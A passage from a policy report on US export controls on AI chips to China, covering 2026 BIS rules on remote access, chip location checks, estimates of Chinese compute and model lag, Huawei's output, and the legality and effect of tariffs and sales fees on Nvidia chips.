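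BIS answered more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. The license requirement still applied to any buyer headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needed the same license as its parent. BIS presented this as a clarification of existing law, so sales made while companies were unsure of the rule could also have been violations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, on its blog CM Trade Law, advised companies to consider reporting possible past violations to BIS.

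The guidance had two large limits. BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, but did not define "bona fide". The guidance also did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 chips in Malaysia could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated renting out computing power as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), avoids directly reversing that position by regulating the chips in the data center. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center when they know it will provide a large volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule applies anywhere outside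 the United States, and officials review applications case by case.

A data center may also take on a Chinese customer years after it buys its chips. The EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item does not move, so the data center's owner or operator needs a license before renting enough of the chips to a Chinese company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not abandoned it.

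The main provisions are:

- **Volume.** The requirement applies above 12 million TPP, counted across all the chips to which Chinese companies have access.
- **Linked data centers.** Facilities count together if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system.
- **Existing services.** A data center that already exceeds the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".
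- **Added countries.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
- **Recommender systems.** The limit on renting does not cover commercial systems that choose products or posts for users of shops and social media.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse status under its export rules. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, an unusual arrangement for a BIS regulation.

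Companies responded within about two weeks. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended related loans. These early reactions are weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

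The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of counting linked data centers to be among the main issues.

### What the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 of them:

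12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a common format for training. Real training runs use only part of this capacity because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would perform:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold for a frontier model. Training at that scale would take:

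10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

Newer chips would not change this result much, because TPP accounts for their speed. The limit allows only about 333 Blackwell B200s, or fewer than five full racks, while Apex's recorded order was for 440 systems.

A developer that stays within the threshold therefore cannot train a frontier model from scratch, but it can still do useful work. With 758 H100s, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take 39 days, and one of 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 13 months. The developer could also use the chips to run experiments, adapt an existing model, or serve a model to customers.

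The rule is much stricter on large training runs than on inference, which is easier to split among several data centers. Chips that train one model have to exchange results frequently, and the connections they need could make the data centers "linked" under the rule. In inference, customers' requests do not depend on one another, so a company could answer them from many separate data centers, each below the limit.

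### Remaining gaps

Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. A sale within the country is not an export, and BIS has treated remote use of the chips as a service. The November rule does not change this, because it applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country.

The same gap lets Chinese companies in the United States buy chips without a license. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and McGuire thinks it may have kept supplying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Selling servers to Aivres in California required no license, although exporting them to a company headquartered in China would have required one. Nvidia now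 says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close much of this gap. BIS could then require a license for renting chips in Texas to a customer in Shanghai. The Senate had not approved the bill by early December, and it is not one of the three export-control acts that Congress is attaching to the annual defense bill. If the Senate passes it, BIS would still have to write rules, and broad ones could also affect ordinary foreign customers of American cloud companies.

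Other gaps depend on what a data center operator knows or chooses to reveal. A customer can rent through an intermediary that conceals its Chinese parent. BIS requires operators to check direct and indirect ownership, but the Megaspeed case shows how hard that can be. The exemption for recommender systems creates a similar problem, because the same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator would have to monitor its customer's work closely to know which they were doing.

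Smugglers may also reroute shipments through other countries. For instance, C4ADS traced shipments through India, which is not one of the five countries BIS added in November. The added license requirements can slow shipments along a known route, but they do not recover chips that have already reached China.

### Checking where a chip is

Officials can inspect a data center, but the owner can move its chips the next day. Location verification would let the manufacturer or the government check repeatedly whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be.

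One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server then measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

maximum distance = response time in milliseconds × 100 kilometers

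If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than this, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from a different machine, so the chip has to protect the key well.

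Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence that Huang says helps detect and prevent smuggling. Software would be much less useful against smugglers than a required check if the chips' owner could switch it off or keep it offline, unless Nvidia or BIS treated missing reports as a reason to investigate.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it is now in the House text of the defense bill. His original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the checks on controlled chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorized place or tampered with it.

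These checks would work best against physical diversion. They could show that chips bought for a data center in Malaysia had left the country, but not who owned the company that bought them. They would not help against a Chinese customer who rented chips that stayed in Malaysia.

Critics object partly on security grounds. Nvidia has argued that building a "kill switch" or backdoor into a chip would give hackers a way to attack it. This is a strong argument against remote shutoff but a weaker one against location checks, which only require the chip to send a signed reply. A badly designed check could still introduce a flaw into thousands of machines.

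Privacy is a harder problem. A database of every large AI cluster would interest foreign intelligence services, and many governments would dislike telling Washington where their computers are. The system could reduce these concerns by recording only whether a chip is inside an approved region, but buyers would have to trust that it collected nothing else.

That distrust could cost American companies sales. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Chinese officials already wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and the proposal gave them a convenient argument for doing so. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia have fewer alternatives, and some might accept a location check if it got them licenses faster.

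## Have chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and their best models have trailed the American frontier by several months. These facts show that export controls worked only if the controls left Chinese developers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have had, and the shortage made their models worse. Both conditions need checking, because Chinese AI companies also have less revenue than their American rivals and can copy methods that others paid to discover.

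### How much computing power does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25 percent. The count includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

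A second estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and Chinese production data. It puts about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about two million, or 12 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

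These totals are uncertain and show little about who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials cannot know how China uses computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers. The largest sites are easier to compare. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

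American controls did not cause the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Since mid-2025 the Chinese government has also kept out Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to license.

There is good evidence that the controls reduced supply. After Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook it as China's leading source of AI computing power. China's largest internet companies evidently had money to buy chips, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards. Egan reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

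### Why Huawei has not filled the gap

Chip controls would have little effect if Chinese factories could replace the missing chips. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million, and each is much more powerful on average. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million:

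880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Like the H20, Huawei's chips may therefore be more competitive for inference than for training.

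Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle. This weakness would exist even without export controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

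Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has coped with the American controls on high-bandwidth memory:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
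| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory and have half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei apparently designed the 950PR for the part of inference when a model reads a prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. More than a quarter of the chips use foreign memory from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could raise this, but even if smugglers brought in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

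Controls on chipmaking machines limit the chips China can make. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips. Huawei plans to compensate by using larger packages and, from 2030, by stacking layers of transistors. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

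Some Chinese companies give a more optimistic account. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can handle a large training run, but that does not show how much time or money Nvidia's chips would have saved, or how many other developers could get 50,000 accelerators.

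### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in months. They combine a Chinese model's results on many tests into one score, then find the date when an American model first reached that score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to score school exams. The method looks at which models solved which tasks, and from that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A lead of 400 points on CAISI's scale means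 ten times the odds of solving a task.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States, although the best open-weight models in 2026 have mostly been Chinese. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports one such estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Epoch AI has made another using its own index.

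| Source | Models compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| The Decoder, citing UK AISI | Best open and closed models | By mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

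News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent.

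A percentage depends heavily on which tests go into it. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5 percent. The best models all get nearly every question right, so their scores can hardly differ by more than that. Scores can differ much more on CAISI's PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 percent. PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train their models on its tasks.

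The choice of test also explains why verdicts on Moonshot's Kimi K3 conflicted in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) treated K3 as refuting the usual estimate that China was six to 12 months behind. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought K3 could cut the gap to weeks.

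Government testers found a much larger difference in cybersecurity. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models produced exploits that let an attacker run any code for 20 flaws on average, and K3 produced none. Cybersecurity is only one field, so these results don't measure K3's overall lag, but they make a gap of a few weeks unlikely.

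EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the most recent claim of a short lag, reports that Moonshot's newer model matched an American one within 93 days. The American model was evidently not the best available, because K3.1 Pro scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a separate index. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the 2026 evidence.

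### What should a shortage of compute do?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a developer can lose its monopoly on an ability and still keep its lead. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, training a model to a given standard costs less, so more developers can afford to do it (the "access effect"). But the leader benefits from the same improvements and can use its larger budget to train a still better model (the "performance effect").

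A simple calculation shows how long the follower should have to wait. Suppose that a leader trains a model with ten units of compute and a follower has only one unit. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold each year, the follower needs 3.3 units after one year and 1.1 after two. It catches up with the leader's original model slightly later:

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Now suppose that the follower's compute also triples each year. Efficiency and growth together give it nine times as much effective compute per year, which halves the wait:

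ln 10 ÷ ln (3 × 3) ≈ 1.05 years

If the leader's compute triples too, it stays ten times the follower's, and the follower keeps reaching each level about 12 to 13 months after the leader.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Ability depends only on compute and the efficiency with which a developer uses it.
- Both developers learn of each efficiency improvement at the same time.
- Both use the same share of their compute for training.
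- The leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower.

The numbers are realistic. By Egan's figure, the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If compute grows at a rate between these two, the predicted lag is 11 to 14 months.

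A ten-to-one compute ratio is reasonable for some individual companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The national ratio is lower, at about seven to one, since America has 72 percent of the world's recent computing power and China has 10 percent. That ratio would produce a lag of just under 11 months.

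Chinese models are therefore closer to the frontier than this calculation predicts. A lag of seven months, with effective compute growing ninefold each year, corresponds to a disadvantage of about 3.6 to one:

9^(7/12) ≈ 3.6

By the same calculation, halving a developer's compute would add a little less than four months to its lag, and cutting it to an eighth would add about 11 months. Chip controls can therefore plausibly delay a rival by months, but they would have to be extremely tight to delay it by several years.

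### Why is the lag shorter than predicted?

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have invented efficient methods that developers elsewhere now use, and a shortage of chips may have encouraged this work. Talent is therefore a plausible explanation, but *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that Chinese developers probably don't innovate faster overall. American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and they have more compute to test ideas. They can also adopt any method that a Chinese company publishes.

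Copying more clearly helps developers that are behind, because they can skip some of the failed experiments. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. But a developer that learns a rival's method still has to complete a new training run, which may take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying did not spare them most of the research.

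Distillation could make a larger difference. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. A reduction of that size could roughly explain why a tenfold disadvantage in compute looks like a 3.6-fold one, though other explanations are possible.

One of those explanations is that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If a Chinese developer with a tenth as much compute used all of it for research, the gap in research compute would be only five to one, and the predicted lag would fall to about nine months. Any Chinese company must use some compute to serve its customers, but one with fewer users can devote a larger share to training.

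Smuggled chips have probably had a modest effect. If they made up a third of China's computing power and developers used them in the same way as legal chips, removing them would have lengthened the national lag by about two months. Chips rented abroad would add to this effect, but nobody has published a reliable total for them.

The United States reversed its policies and never kept a strict one in place for long. The measured lag therefore reflects controls that allowed some strong chips through, such as the H800 and the H20, and left others available to rent, so it cannot show what a strict ban would have done.

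### Evidence that the shortage hurt

The best direct evidence comes from particular projects. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western hardware in 2025. DeepSeek would have had little reason to accept the delay if it could have bought any chip it wanted, although Chinese officials also press companies to use domestic chips.

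Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Chinese chief executives may talk about shortages to excuse a weak model, ask their government for help, or persuade Washington to relax its rules. But Liang's complaint about chip bans and Tang's warning are awkward for companies trying to convince customers that their models match American ones. Both deserve more weight than Huawei's claim to have overcome the restrictions, which helps Huawei sell chips.

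The size of Chinese training runs is consistent with a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many. GPT-5 scored about five points higher on Epoch AI's index. But more compute does not guarantee a better model, since Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite taking an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, several times as many.

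The French developer Mistral is a useful comparison because France has faced few American chip restrictions. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek-R1, which had come out four months earlier. The comparison is rough because Medium 3 was not meant to be Mistral's largest possible model. Still, it suggests that legal access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier, and that Chinese developers might have trailed American ones to some extent even without controls.

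Comparing China's lag before and after the controls would be better, but the first chip rule took effect in October 2022 and Epoch AI's measurements begin in 2023, so there is no comparable earlier figure.

### Did the gap widen as expected?

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that China would match American models that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. Egan, by contrast, wrote in July that the gap between American and Chinese AI abilities "should widen" if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China.

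RAND's prediction held for computing power but not for models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145. Egan's expectation had not come true by late 2026 either. CAISI's estimate of the gap went from 8 months in April to 6 in June, and UK AISI's range for open models fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. These small changes may partly reflect which company had recently released a model, but none of them is evidence that the gap is widening.

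One condition of Egan's forecast was not met, so this does not refute the reasoning behind it. Washington loosened its restrictions on chip sales in the second half of 2025 instead of tightening them, and Chinese companies kept renting advanced chips abroad until the November 2026 rule. Computing power also takes time to affect models. A developer can use a chip for years, and Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory that it is only now using up.

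The next year or two should be a better test of chip controls. Huawei will have to depend more on Chinese memory, data centers abroad will need licenses to serve large Chinese customers, and American companies are building sites with millions of chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and links this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag is still about six months at the end of 2027 despite a larger gap in compute, the case for the controls will be considerably weaker.

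### What have the controls cost?

Nvidia reported no sales of its H20 chip in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, after the United States began requiring a license to export it. H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, Geopolitechs reports. American policy was the main cause, because Chinese officials had not yet begun their campaign against the chip.

However, comparing two quarters does not show how much Nvidia lost in the long run. Its data-center computing revenue was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and it sold $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China. When buyers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can use the same factory capacity for another customer, so a lost Chinese order may cost it little, but the loss would matter more in a slump.

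Smaller suppliers have fewer alternatives. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied them in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used supply-chain records to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls, then compared these suppliers' share prices with those predicted from wider market movements. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

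The study found that affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. It found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so its total is not an estimate of what the AI chip rules cost. Share prices also reflect the losses investors feared at the time, which may differ from the companies' eventual losses.

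The controls may also have sped up China's switch to domestic chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei based this forecast on orders it had already received, which makes it better evidence than a general sales target. But revenue figures don't show how much of the growth came from American controls, which removed the best foreign chips from the market, and how much came from the Chinese government discouraging companies from buying the foreign chips that remained.

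### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters argue that the controls have preserved a large and lasting American advantage. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should therefore keep its restrictions. Epoch AI's production estimates support his claim about Huawei. A lead of a few months in models can also be valuable, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before an equally capable open-weight model becomes available. When Kimi K3 completed the government testers' simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, four closed American models had already done so.

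That kind of lead is temporary. The UK institute warns that increasingly capable open models create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Chip controls can delay the release of a downloadable model that can break into a company's network, but the delay helps only if companies and governments use it to improve their defenses.

Critics object that the controls protect a US lead in training while China gains users. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls can buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The article acknowledges that downloads are a poor measure of revenue or business use. They are also only loosely connected to chip controls,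 although a company that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers has one more reason to release models those customers can run themselves.

The argument that controls created a competitor is more persuasive for chips than for models. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's instead, and those sales pay for better designs, factories and software. But China was investing heavily in its chip industry before the controls began, so some of this would have happened anyway. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines also limit how many chips Huawei can produce, regardless of demand. A ban on chips without those controls would be much more likely to create a strong competitor.

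Selling more chips to China would weaken Huawei but also strengthen Chinese AI developers now. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so the roughly one million H200s that Washington approved for Chinese buyers would provide more computing power than everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Beijing seems to see the same trade-off, and it has let in only a small share of those chips, which leaves its AI developers short of computing power but brings Huawei customers.

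## What do tariffs, sales fees and trade deals add?

A ban on chip sales blocks the purchase, and the seller loses the revenue. A tariff or sales fee allows the purchase but gives the government part of the money, so it limits a rival's computing power only if it makes chips too expensive. In a trade deal, a government offers chips, or relief from a restriction, in return for something it wants. An export control that began as a security measure can therefore become part of a negotiation over tariffs or minerals.

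### Two charges on sales to China

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H20. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the money but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The legal basis for the 15 percent charge was weak. Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to strike down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the shipper used. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same defect, since it also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for considering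 a license application. The government could have replied that H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China are not exports from any American state, and that the companies had agreed to pay.

Trump set a 25 percent rate for the H200 and used an import tariff to collect it. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under it. Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on January 15, 2026, the same day as the new license policy for the H200.

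The tariff applies to the H200s when they enter the United States for the testing that the license policy requires. Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim 99 percent of the duty through a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for these chips, since otherwise Nvidia would get almost all the money back.

The proclamation never names the H200. As White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains, it covers chips within two narrow bands of total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth:

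| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832; 4,800) |
| Second | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,920; 6,000) |

The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so it falls outside the first band. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful for either band.

The tariff has a clearer statutory basis than the H20 arrangement had, but the constitutional objection remains. H200s are now exported from an American state. The proclamation exempts nearly every use inside the United States, and White & Case concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay. A court could therefore treat the tariff as an export tax in substance. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, wrote that the charge appears to have been a condition for letting a major American company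 keep selling to China. The government's best answer is that Nvidia owes the tariff on import, and that Congress has no duty to refund it when the chips leave.

The tariff also fits its official reasoning poorly. Commerce found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and so depends on imports. Yet the tariff exempts imported chips that Americans use and applies to those that go on to China. Nvidia would be the most obvious company to challenge the tariff, but it also needs licenses from the same government.

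The H20 charge cannot have raised much. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. The H200 charge applies to much larger sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and it owed about $600 million on them if it declared the same value at customs.

### Would the charge deter a buyer?

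At a price of $30,000, the charge on one H200 is:

$30,000 × 0.25 = $7,500

If Nvidia passed on the whole $7,500 charge, an H200 would cost $37,500. Eight would cost $300,000, not counting the rest of the server. In late October 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000 at seven yuan to the dollar). Buyers who pay such prices would be unlikely to give up because of an extra $7,500 a chip. When a license limits how many chips a seller can supply, the charge may not raise the price at all, because buyers were already bidding as much as the chips were worth to them. In that case, the seller or a reseller earns less.

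The charge matters more to a buyer who could use Huawei's chips instead. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, and Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000. Two of them would roughly match an H200 on this measure and cost $40,000, which is $10,000 more than the H200 before the charge. The charge removes three quarters of that difference. But Huawei can't make enough of these chips to replace Nvidia's.

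Suppose that a Chinese developer has a fixed budget and pays the full charge on every chip. It can buy 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, as many chips. If its effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold a year, as in the earlier estimate of the Chinese lag, the loss sets it back by:

ln 1.25 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.10 years, or about five weeks

This is close to the largest effect the charge could have, because developers also use chips they already own, smuggled chips and rented ones. A much higher rate would have more effect, but at some point buyers would stop buying and the charge would work like a ban.

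Beijing's limits on imports have been a greater obstacle to H200 sales than the price. The tariff also adds to Nvidia's risk, because the company owes it when the chips reach the United States for testing, before it knows whether Beijing will let them into China.

The charge also gives Washington a financial reason to approve sales. If each chip sells for $30,000, the charge would raise $7.5 billion on the roughly one million H200s that Washington approved. That is a small part of the federal budget, but officials who want to tighten the controls would have to explain why the government should give up the money.

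### Do tariffs raise costs for American developers?

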